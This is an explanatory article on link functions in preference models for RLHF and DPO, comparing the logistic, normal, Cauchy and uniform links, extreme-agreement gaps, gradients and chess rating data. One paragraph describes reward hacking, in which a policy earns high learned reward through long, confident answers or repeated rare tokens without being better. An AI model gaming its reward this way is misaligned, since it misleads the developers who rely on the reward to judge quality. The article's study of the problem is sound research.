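# Link functions in preference models and how they behave at extreme rewards

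## How pairwise choices become rewards

A preference model is a statistical model of choices between two options. Developers of language models use one to turn human judgements into a training signal. People read a prompt and two answers and pick the answer they like better. A fitting procedure then searches for numerical scores, called rewards, that would account for the picks. The model's link function converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person picks the first answer. The usual link is the logistic curve. Other links differ from it mainly where nearly everyone picks the same answer.

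*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method much of its present shape. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and said which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a score, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the approach is known, later became a standard way to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

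### Rewards plus noise

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, whose rewards are r(A) and r(B). If rewards alone decided the matter, everyone would pick the answer with the higher reward every time, and people plainly don't. The random-utility account, which economists and psychologists developed long before language models, adds a random term to each reward at each judgement. The person picks whichever answer has the higher total:

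r(A) + noise(A) > r(B) + noise(B)

Write d for the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). The person picks A exactly when noise(B) − noise(A) is less than d. The probability of that event is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, evaluated at d, and this function is the link F:

P(A over B) = F(d)

The distribution chosen for the noise therefore determines the link function F. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) requires only that F increase and that F(−d) = 1 − F(d). The second condition means that the order of the answers doesn't matter, and it implies that F(0) = 1/2.

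*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the difference of two independent noise terms follows a logistic distribution if each term follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape). The link is then logistic. If the noise is normal, the link is the cumulative normal curve of Thurstone's 1927 model.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the noise to which annotator happens to get the question. Each answer has a fixed true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the answer with the higher total. The same formula also follows if a single person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. A 75% share for A could therefore mean that a quarter of people firmly prefer B, or that everyone leans towards A but picks B a quarter of the time.

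### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

The logistic link gives the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is the strength of i divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength to the exponential of a reward turns this into

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

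Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the chance of a win from the difference in points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know the same model as the binary logit.

Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 75 pick A. For any candidate gap d, the log-likelihood of that result is

75 log F(d) + 25 log(1 − F(d))

Under the logistic link, the slope of this expression is 75 − 100 F(d), which is zero when F(d) = 0.75. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. When a pair is fitted on its own, as here, the fitted gap always equals the log-odds of the observed share. Developers usually flip the sign and minimise a loss of −ln F(d) for each comparison, where d is now the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At a gap of 1.10, each choice of A adds 0.29 to the loss and each choice of B adds 1.39.

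Training data rarely look like this example. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard of chatbots, where 130 systems took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each system on average, so the scores rest on plenty of direct evidence. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. A single vote is always unanimous, so fitting that pair alone would push the gap between its rewards up without limit. Two things limit the gap in practice. The rewards come from a neural network, which has to score similar answers similarly, and developers stop training early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is a single pass through the data.

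Comparisons also leave the overall level of rewards for each prompt undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the gaps between them, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and, once training is done, the same best policy. So when annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a reward of 4 for an answer about cooking and 2 for an answer about tax law doesn't show which answer is better. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and constant spread, partly because the data leave the rewards' position "underdetermined".

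The unit of reward is also a convention. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the noise an explicit scale, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Binary choices then reveal only the reward gap divided by that scale, so doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. The standard logistic link fixes the scale at 1, so a gap of 1.10 means 1.10 units of noise.

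### From rewards to a trained model

There are two common routes from comparisons to a trained language model. The older one starts by fitting a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer. A second stage then trains the policy, the model that will actually write the answers, to maximise

average learned reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

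The reference policy is the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models match, and β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026.

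The first reason concerns reward hacking, in which a policy earns high learned reward without being better by the standard the reward was meant to capture. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that over all stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, this leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from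 a proxy that tracks the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and looks for the point where optimisation breaks the correlation and the result is worse than the reference.

The exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If A's reward exceeds B's by d, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(d/β). For the example's gap of ln 3, the odds triple when β = 1 and rise by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, when β = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that reward errors that look minor can grow in this way once a policy optimises the reward.

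Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the second route, runs the same solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward and get β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two answers to one prompt. What remains is

d = βρ

where the log-ratio gap ρ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Substituting βρ for d in the Bradley-Terry loss gives −log F(βρ), and gradient descent can minimise this directly on the language model, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

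DPO removes the reward model but keeps the link function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) lists a known logistic link among the method's assumptions, separate from the choice of divergence penalty. Another link function could replace the logistic one, but *Sign-SZPO* (2025) says that most methods of this kind require the link function to be known.

### Link, loss and objective transform

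Papers on preference models use three different functions, often with similar symbols, and the standard version of each involves the logistic function or its inverse.

| Function | Input | Output | Standard choice | What "bounded" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, F | Reward gap d | Probability that a person picks the first answer | Logistic | The noise has a limited range, so certainty arrives at a finite gap |
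| Training loss, f | Fitted gap, d or βρ | Penalty on one comparison | −log F | One badly fitted comparison can cost only so much |
| Objective transform, Ψ | Preference probability | What that probability is worth to the policy | Log-odds | Even a unanimous preference has finite worth |

The link is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong. The developer chooses the training loss, which may follow from a link, as −log F does, but doesn't have to. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as ordinary classification and allows a broad family of convex losses on the gap, explicitly without assuming that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. One loss in its table, the Savage loss, equals 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² and never exceeds 1, while the logistic loss keeps growing as the fit gets worse.

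*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces the objective transform, Ψ. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one drawn from a comparison distribution. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, then Ψ(p) is the reward gap, and the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. The paper's own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1.

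These are easy to confuse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the DPO training loss, −log F(βρ), as DPO's Ψ, although in the original Ψ acts on a probability. Lambert assigns the log-odds to IPO, for which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the identity. IPO helps tell the transform and the training loss apart because its transform is bounded while its loss, a squared error, is not. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts DPO's unbounded implicit reward with IPO's bounded preferences, but this contrast concerns what the policy maximises, not the noise in human judgement.

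### From 60% to 99.9%

Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B. The logistic link then gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A normal link whose noise difference has a standard deviation of 1.6 gives the same figure, and the two links stay close at somewhat larger gaps. At a gap of 1.10, the logistic link predicts that 75.0% of people prefer A and the normal link predicts 75.4%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of judgements to detect.

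An agreement rate of 99.9% corresponds to a reward gap of 6.91 under the logistic link and 4.95 under the normal link. A gap of 6.91 implies one disagreement in a thousand under the logistic link, but about eight in a million under the normal link.

Preference data do little to distinguish one extreme preference from another. If 99.9% of people prefer one option, a panel of 100 will be unanimous about 90% of the time, and if 99% prefer it, the panel will still be unanimous more than a third of the time. Small panels have the same problem with much weaker preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few labels (three people will all agree about half the time). A logistic model can fit a unanimous record exactly only if the reward gap is infinite. The size of a large fitted gap therefore depends heavily on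 the assumed curve and on whatever keeps the fitted gap finite.

Policy optimisation then exponentiates the difference. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds for the 60% pair by 1.5 under either link, and the odds for the 99.9% pair by 999 under the logistic link and about 140 under the normal link. Halving β raises the last two factors to roughly a million and twenty thousand.

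## What the shape of the noise does to the spacing of scores

The normal link is the older of the two. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone sought to place things like handwriting samples, children's drawings and opinions on public disputes on a numerical scale, using only judgements about which of two had more of some quality. People sometimes contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice, and Thurstone attributed this to fluctuations in how much of the quality each item seems to have at the moment. His scale spaces the items so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution.

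Thurstone called this a definition, not an assumption, because no scale exists until somebody constructs one. The definition can still fail a test, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal for one item should also make them normal for neighbouring items. Thurstone thought only one shape of distribution could pass. A rectangular (uniform) distribution led to "gross discrepancies" between predicted and observed shares. Thurstone suggested trying triangular and other shapes, and kept the normal curve because its scale values agreed closely with the data.

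In the simplest version, Case V, every item fluctuates by the same amount. The distance between two items, in units of one item's standard deviation, is √2 times the z-score of the observed share. If 75% of judgements favour A, the z-score is 0.674 and the distance is 0.95. Statisticians often call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model, after Mosteller's 1951 work. Thurstone's law strictly concerned one observer judging the same pair many times, but he thought it safe to extend it to a group that was "not split in some curious way". Annotators with opposed tastes would break that condition.

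Thurstone also saw that near-unanimous pairs give little information about distance, and gave a formula for weighting them. By that formula, a 99% share counts about a ninth as much as a 55% share from the same number of judgements, and a 99.99% share counts about one four-hundredth as much.

### Why Gumbel noise gives the logistic link

The logistic link came from work that didn't start with noise. Zermelo proposed a model of this kind for chess tournaments in 1929, and Bradley and Terry arrived at theirs in 1952 by giving each item a strength. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a short history of the idea, quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to compare items on the logarithms of their strengths. These logarithms are the rewards in a modern preference model. In 1959 Luce reached the same formula from his Choice Axiom, under which the chance of choosing an option from any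 set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. Adding a third option therefore never changes the ratio between the chances of the first two.

Gumbel noise connects this formula to Thurstone's picture. A Gumbel variable g satisfies P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Let T = exp(−g). Then P(T > t) = exp(−t), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, once per unit of time on average. A person picks A when

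r(A) + g(A) > r(B) + g(B)

Exponentiating both sides and taking reciprocals turns this into

T(A)/exp(r(A)) < T(B)/exp(r(B))

Each side is now the waiting time for an alarm that rings at rate exp(r), and the person picks the answer whose alarm rings first. The chance that A's alarm rings first is its share of the combined rate, exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), which is the Bradley-Terry model. With three or more alarms, the same argument gives Luce's rule.

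The race also shows how close the two classic links are. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) describes a contest in which points arrive at random and the first player to reach a set number wins. A target of one point gives the Bradley-Terry model. As the target rises, each player's waiting time becomes a sum of many small waits, and the model approaches Thurstone's.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that a logistic link on pairs does not require Gumbel noise. Other noise distributions give the same choice probabilities, although the known example has a page-long formula and no obvious psychological meaning. If people also choose among three options, and their noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom. A normal link, by contrast, requires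 each noise term to be normal even when people only compare pairs. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would always determine the noise distribution, but later found a counterexample.

Yellott also proved that, within this family of models, only Gumbel noise keeps the choice probabilities the same when every option is replaced by the same number of identical copies, whatever that number is. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. With Gumbel noise it does, because the highest of ten draws is another Gumbel draw shifted up by ln 10, so every drink's score rises by the same amount. The highest of ten normal draws also moves up, but its spread narrows, so the favourite drink becomes more likely to be chosen as the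 number of copies grows.

Preference training on pairs doesn't depend on any of this being true, because it uses only the difference between two noise terms. A good logistic fit to pairs is therefore weak evidence for Luce's axiom.

### What each link does to near-unanimous pairs

Other noise distributions give other links. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) lists linear and Cauchy links among those that researchers have studied for particular applications. For comparison, the table below scales the reward gap in each link so that the slope at zero is 1/4, as it is for the logistic link. A small change in the reward gap near an even split then has the same effect under every link.

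| Distribution of the noise difference | Gap at 75% | Gap at 99% | Gap at 99.9% | Gap at 99.99% | 99.99% gap ÷ 75% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.996 | 1.9996 | 2.0 |
| Triangular | 1.17 | 3.43 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.4 |
| Normal | 1.08 | 3.71 | 4.93 | 5.93 | 5.5 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 4.60 | 6.91 | 9.21 | 8.4 |
| Laplace | 1.39 | 7.82 | 12.43 | 17.03 | 12.3 |
| Cauchy | 1.27 | 40.5 | 405 | 4,053 | 3,183 |

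(The normal gap at 99.9% is slightly below the 4.95 given earlier because that figure came from matching the curves at 60% agreement.)

Each time the dissenting share falls by a factor of ten, the gap in scores grows by about 2.3 under the logistic link. Under the normal link the increments shrink, from 1.22 between 99% and 99.9% agreement to 1.00 between 99.9% and 99.99%. Under the Cauchy link the gap itself grows tenfold, so near-unanimity requires an enormous gap. Cauchy noise often takes extreme values, so some dissent remains likely even when the gap is large. At a gap of 9.21, the logistic link predicts one dissent in 10,000, while the Cauchy link predicts more than 400.

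Uniform noise on the difference between two scores has the opposite effect. The link is F(d) = 1/2 + d/4 between −2 and 2, so a win is certain once the gap reaches 2. Answers that win 99% and 99.99% of comparisons against the same rival end up only 0.04 apart. Beyond a gap of 2, the data can't distinguish one gap from another, and the model rules out even one win for the lower-scored answer. Two independent noise terms with the same distribution can never have a uniform difference, because the characteristic function of such a difference is never negative, while that of a uniform distribution sometimes is. If each answer has its own uniform noise, the difference is triangular. Thurstone's remark about rectangular distributions concerns this case.

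Some recent reward models bound the scores without fixing a link function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to output a probability for each rating on a finite scale, so every answer has its own noise distribution. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every score follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The method beat earlier reward models by 2.9% to 7.4% in accuracy, but it also changes how the network produces its scores, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of bounded noise.

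Rescaling can't make these links agree. If a developer stretches the normal link until its gap at 99.99% equals the logistic 9.21, its gap at 75% becomes 1.67 instead of 1.10, and a gap of 1.10 predicts only 67% agreement. The ratios in the last column of the table show the general problem, because rescaling a link doesn't change its ratio. Yellott proved that two links that increase continuously and never reach certainty allow exactly the same sets of pairwise probabilities only if one is a stretched copy of the other.

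The spacing of scores matters for policy training because the optimal policy depends on the score gap d divided by β. Changing β rescales every reward by the same factor, so retuning it can make two links produce the same policy odds at only one preference level. With β = 1, a 99.99% preference multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 under the uniform link, 378 under the normal link and 9,999 under the logistic link. Under the Cauchy link, the multiplier has 1,761 digits.

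### How much data it takes to tell links apart

People who fit these models to real comparisons have mostly found that the link makes little difference. Luce's 1959 book included a table in which the logistic and normal predictions for pairs were virtually identical. Yellott reports that the normal, logistic and Laplace links all fitted a large set of pairwise data, published by Dawkins in 1969, very well. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) cites Stern (1992) and Chambers and Cox (1967) for the view that the fitted models are usually very similar.

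The logistic and normal curves predict similar probabilities. With their slopes matched at zero, they never differ by more than 1.8 percentage points. But a fit that is good to within two points gives almost no information about whether one dissenter in 10,000 means a gap of 5.9 or 9.2. Much of the classical data also came from the middle of the curve. Thurstone noted that psychological scales rest on differences that people can barely detect, if at all. Zhang and Ying similarly limit their verdict to options that are close in utility, where they describe the logistic and normal links as often the most accurate.

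No number of judgements on a single pair can distinguish two links, because any observed share short of unanimity fits some gap under either. It takes at least three answers. Suppose that 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so each link makes a prediction about a comparison it hasn't seen:

| Link | Predicted share preferring A to C |
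|---|---|
| Cauchy | 94.9% |
| Laplace | 98.0% |
| Logistic | 98.8% |
| Normal | 99.5% |
| Uniform | 100% |

A single vote for C would rule out the uniform link. Distinguishing the Cauchy link from the logistic one takes a little over 100 judgements of each pair. Distinguishing the normal link from the logistic one, with a test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 1,500 judgements of A against C if the two 90% shares are exact. If those shares are estimated from samples of the same size, it takes closer to 2,000 per pair.

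The links are harder to test at more extreme preferences. If both of the smaller steps are 99% preferences, the logistic link predicts one vote for C in about 9,800, and the normal link predicts fewer than two in a million. Rejecting the logistic link would take about 29,000 judgements without a single vote for C. Even that result would be fragile, because the logistic prediction would fall by half if the true shares were 99.3% instead of 99%. Careless answers can also hide the difference. If someone answers at random once in 5,000 judgements, those answers alone produce about as many votes for C as the logistic link predicts in total.

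The test also assumes that all three answers can be scored on a single scale and that the noise is the same for every pair. If A and B are essays and C is a poem, people may be less consistent in comparisons involving C, and the prediction could fail even if the link is correct. Training sets for reward models typically hold one judgement per pair, so they can't be used for this test directly.

### Chess ratings at large gaps

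Chess is a rare source of data on the far end of the curve, because players of very different strength sometimes meet and the results are public. Arpad Elo, who designed the standard rating system, assumed that a player's performance varies normally from game to game, with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of about 283. The international chess federation, FIDE, has kept this approach. FIDE (2003) describes its formula as derived from the normal distribution, and the conversion table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), closely follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 286 for most of its range.

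The US Chess Federation moved to a logistic curve, on which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The change hardly matters for moderate rating gaps, because an expected score of 75% corresponds to 193 points in the FIDE table and 191 on the logistic curve. At 99%, the gaps are 677 and 798 points. A perfect score has no finite equivalent on either curve, and FIDE calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" in its regulations and enters 800 points as a notional value.

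FIDE also limits how far the curve applies. Until the end of 2021, it counted any rating difference above 400 points as 400, which capped the stronger player's expected score at 92%. From January 2022 to February 2024, a player could benefit from this only once per tournament, according to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*. FIDE then lifted the once-per-tournament restriction. On 1 October 2025 it removed the cap for players rated 2650 or above, about 70 people, so the full difference now counts in all their games.

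In Friedel (2025), *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas reports on 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. This is well above 92%, the maximum expected score under the 400 point cap, but below what either uncapped curve predicts. Every gap in the sample exceeded 600 points, where the normal curve gives at least 98.2% and the logistic curve at least 96.9%. Most gaps must have been larger than the minimum, which would make the predictions for the whole sample higher still.

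These games suggest that upsets at large gaps are more common than the normal curve implies, but the result is only seven points short of a perfect score. Some amateurs may also have been stronger than their ratings indicated, which would look the same as extra noise in the games. Draws also complicate the comparison, because they count as half a point and have no counterpart in a forced choice between two answers.

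Small errors at this end of the curve can change whether a rating rises or falls. Sonas gives the example of a grandmaster who plays 13 such games and scores 12.5, a typical result. With the cap, the expected score is 12 and the player gains 5 rating points. Without it, the expected score is 13 and the player loses 5. Under the old rule, a win always earned at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. The change came weeks after Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins in two American events against players rated as low as 1800. FIDE's chief executive announced it with the words "No more farming". Sonas would have preferred a cap of 500 or 600 points, which would limit the expected score to 96% or 98%. He also objects that the new rule treats players rated 2650 and 2649 very differently.

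For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE's *Table of changes* (2024) proposed another remedy, leaving a game unrated if the gap is 600 points or more and one player is rated above 2600. This avoids having to decide what the curve should look like for those games, but it also discards the evidence they provide.

### Where the normal link is still in use

Outside chess, people often choose between the two models for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for behavioural researchers, gives several reasons for choosing Bradley-Terry over Thurstone's model: the logistic function has a simple formula, unlike the cumulative normal; Bradley-Terry has many extensions available; and the two models produce nearly identical estimates.

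The normal link is the convenient choice when uncertainty about the rewards is also normal. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses it to help a person choose a language model. The user compares answers from two models at a time, and the system has to find a good match within a limited number of rounds and a fixed budget. Its Gaussian-process prior treats the user's rewards for all the models as jointly normal and lets similar models have similar rewards. A comparison between two models therefore also shifts the estimates for others that the user hasn't tried.

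After some comparisons, the exact distribution of the rewards is no longer normal, so Nguyen and colleagues replace it with a normal approximation. The predicted chance that one model beats another is then

Φ(mean gap / √(noise variance + variance of the gap))

where Φ is the standard cumulative normal and both variances refer to the difference between the two models. Uncertainty about the rewards simply adds to the noise in the user's choices. Suppose that the mean gap is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6. If the system knew the gap exactly, it would predict a 99.9% preference. If its uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the prediction drops to 93%. The same calculation with a logistic link means averaging a logistic curve over a normal distribution, which has no closed form and needs a further approximation.

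## Gradients when nearly everyone agrees

Training adjusts a preference model's rewards in small steps down the gradient of the loss. The link function determines how strongly each label moves the rewards, and link functions differ most when a label favors the option with a much lower reward.

Suppose that the model currently scores A above B by a gap d. Write f(d) for the slope of the link at that gap, which is also the density of the noise difference there. If the next label favours A, it agrees with the scores. The loss is −ln F(d), and gradient descent widens the gap in proportion to

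f(d) / F(d)

If the next label favours B, it contradicts the scores. The loss is −ln(1 − F(d)), and gradient descent narrows the gap in proportion to

f(d) / (1 − F(d))

Statisticians call the second expression the hazard rate. In a study of lifespans, the hazard rate at age 80 is the risk of dying at that age among people who have reached it. Here, a person picks B only if the noise in B's favour exceeds d. If the hazard rate is high, the chance of such noise drops steeply around d, so a slightly smaller gap would make the label much less surprising. If the hazard rate is low, noise that exceeds d often exceeds it by a lot, so a slightly smaller gap would hardly change how surprising the label is.

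For the logistic link, f(d) = F(d)(1 − F(d)), so an agreeing label has a pull of 1 − F(d) and a contradicting label has a pull of F(d). Each pull is the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. The table compares these pulls with those of other links, again with each link's slope at zero set to 1/4.

| Distribution of the noise difference | Contradicting label, gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 | Agreeing label, gap 5 |
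|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1.00 | Infinite loss | Infinite loss | 0 |
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.14 | 4.02 | 0.0018 |
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0067 |
| Laplace | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| Cauchy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.017 |

Under the logistic link, the gradient magnitude from a label that contradicts the reward gap levels off at 1. Under the normal link, it keeps growing roughly in proportion to the gap, so one mistaken label at a gap of 10 produces a gradient about four times as large as under the logistic link. Under the Cauchy link, it peaks at 0.57, at a gap of about 0.55, and then decays towards zero. Under the uniform-noise link, it is 1/(2 − d), where d is the gap, so it reaches 10 at a gap of 1.9 and diverges at 2. Past that point, the loss is infinite and provides no usable gradient.

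At large gaps, each agreeing label contributes very little gradient, but there are usually many more agreeing labels than dissenting ones. Suppose 19 of 20 people prefer A and the current gap is 5. Under the logistic link, the 19 agreeing labels contribute a total gradient of 0.13 towards a wider gap, and the single dissenting label contributes 0.99 towards a narrower one, so the gap shrinks until the two balance at ln 19, or 2.94. Under the normal link, the gradients are 0.035 and 2.14, and they balance at a gap of 2.62. Under the Cauchy link, the agreeing labels have the larger total gradient, 0.31 against 0.19, so the gap widens until it reaches 8.0.

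The link controls only part of the update to a neural network. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the Bradley-Terry gradient into two factors, the prediction error, which is the pull described above, and the sensitivity of the gap to the network's weights. The sensitivity grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. A refusal and a harmful reply lie far apart, while two programs that differ by one bug lie close together, so training may correct a misranked pair of such programs only weakly. Xie and colleagues found that gradients rose with distance even among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, measured relative to a running average, improved reward models by more than 5% on a benchmark's reasoning questions. Using another link would change the prediction-error factor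 but not this distance effect.

### The price of the Cauchy link's tolerance

A low pull on contradicted labels is useful when some labels are wrong. *Hug and Hop* (2019), which uses Cauchy regression as a test case for a sampling algorithm, cites Koenker and Yoon (2009) for the point that logistic and normal links are not robust when a nearly certain prediction turns out wrong, perhaps because somebody recorded the data incorrectly. (Adding a lapse rate to the model is another way to allow for such errors.)

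The tolerance has limits. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022) studies a related problem, regression on ordered ratings, and shows that an outlier's influence on the fitted model is unbounded under the logistic and normal links. Under the Cauchy link the influence is bounded but never falls back to zero, and in experiments the predictions still got worse as the share of outliers rose. The hazard rates may explain this. A label's pull on the weights is its pull on the gap times the difference between the two answers' features. If an outlier has features ten times as large, its gap is also about ten times as large. The Cauchy hazard rate falls by about the same factor, so the product levels off instead of vanishing.

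The Cauchy link also makes the loss non-convex. With a convex loss, the gradient from a contradicting label can never shrink as the reward gap grows, so only a non-convex loss can discount such a label when the gap is large. However, training on a non-convex loss can stop at several different points.

Suppose that other comparisons have already fixed one answer's reward at 0 and another's at 20. A new answer loses once to the first and beats the second once. Under the logistic link, the loss has a single minimum at a reward of 10, which contradicts both labels equally. Under the Cauchy link, the loss has two equally good minima, near −3 and 23. Each fits one label and contradicts the other, and the loss between them is highest at 10. Which minimum gradient descent reaches depends on the new answer's initial reward.

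Work on classification has found the same trade-off. In an illustration in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (2019), mislabelled examples far from the class boundary distorted a network trained on the logistic loss, and a bounded loss reduced the effect. (The Cauchy loss is unbounded but grows only logarithmically with the gap.) Experiments in *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) indicated that non-convexity was crucial for robustness to both outliers and wrong labels. *Ranking via Robust Binary Classification and Parallel Parameter Estimation in Large-Scale Data* (2014) notes that non-convex losses are harder to optimise.

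### When no finite gap fits

If all 20 people prefer A, no opposing label limits the estimated gap, so it is infinite under the logistic, normal, Laplace and Cauchy links. Under the uniform-noise link, any gap of 2 or more fits equally well. If one of the 20 switches to B, the logistic estimate falls from infinity to 2.94.

With more than two answers, a finite solution doesn't require disagreement on every pair. Ford found the exact condition for the Bradley-Terry model in 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state it in terms of teams. The estimates are all finite if and only if the teams can't be divided into two groups where one group won every game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses the same condition with a graph in which an arrow runs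 from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The condition holds if the arrows lead from every item to every other.

For example, suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of five, and both always beat C. The reward gap between A and B is ln 1.5, but C's reward goes to minus infinity. A single win for C over B would make all three rewards finite, even if C never beats A.

*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) proves that a condition like Ford's determines whether the best-fitting rewards stay bounded for a wider class of noise models, beyond the logistic model. It also shows that the log-likelihood is concave for normal and Gumbel noise, so it cannot have separate peaks like those in the Cauchy example. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes that the condition is more likely to fail when the items differ greatly in strength or when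 few pairs have been compared.

The same problem occurs in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, statisticians call the data separable. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and improves the fit, so no finite weights are best. The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on differences between items, and Butler and Whelan use this connection. Their procedure finds the comparisons that the best fit gives a probability of 0 or 1, removes them, and estimates the rest. If no chain of results connects two items in either direction, any probability for that pair is consistent with the data.

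### One label per pair

Preference datasets fail Ford's condition almost everywhere, because a typical answer appears in only one comparison, with one label. Reward models avoid this problem by predicting rewards from features that answers share. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall's 1973 linear version of Bradley-Terry.

When comparisons share features, a reward model can treat their single votes somewhat like a vote share. Suppose that a reward model uses only length, and that the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons, each with one label. Every pair is unanimous, but no weight on length classifies them all correctly. The best fit gives the longer answer a finite advantage of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The advantage stays finite because the model can't tell the 300 exceptions from the rest. A large network may have enough features to tell them apart, which would make the data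 separable.

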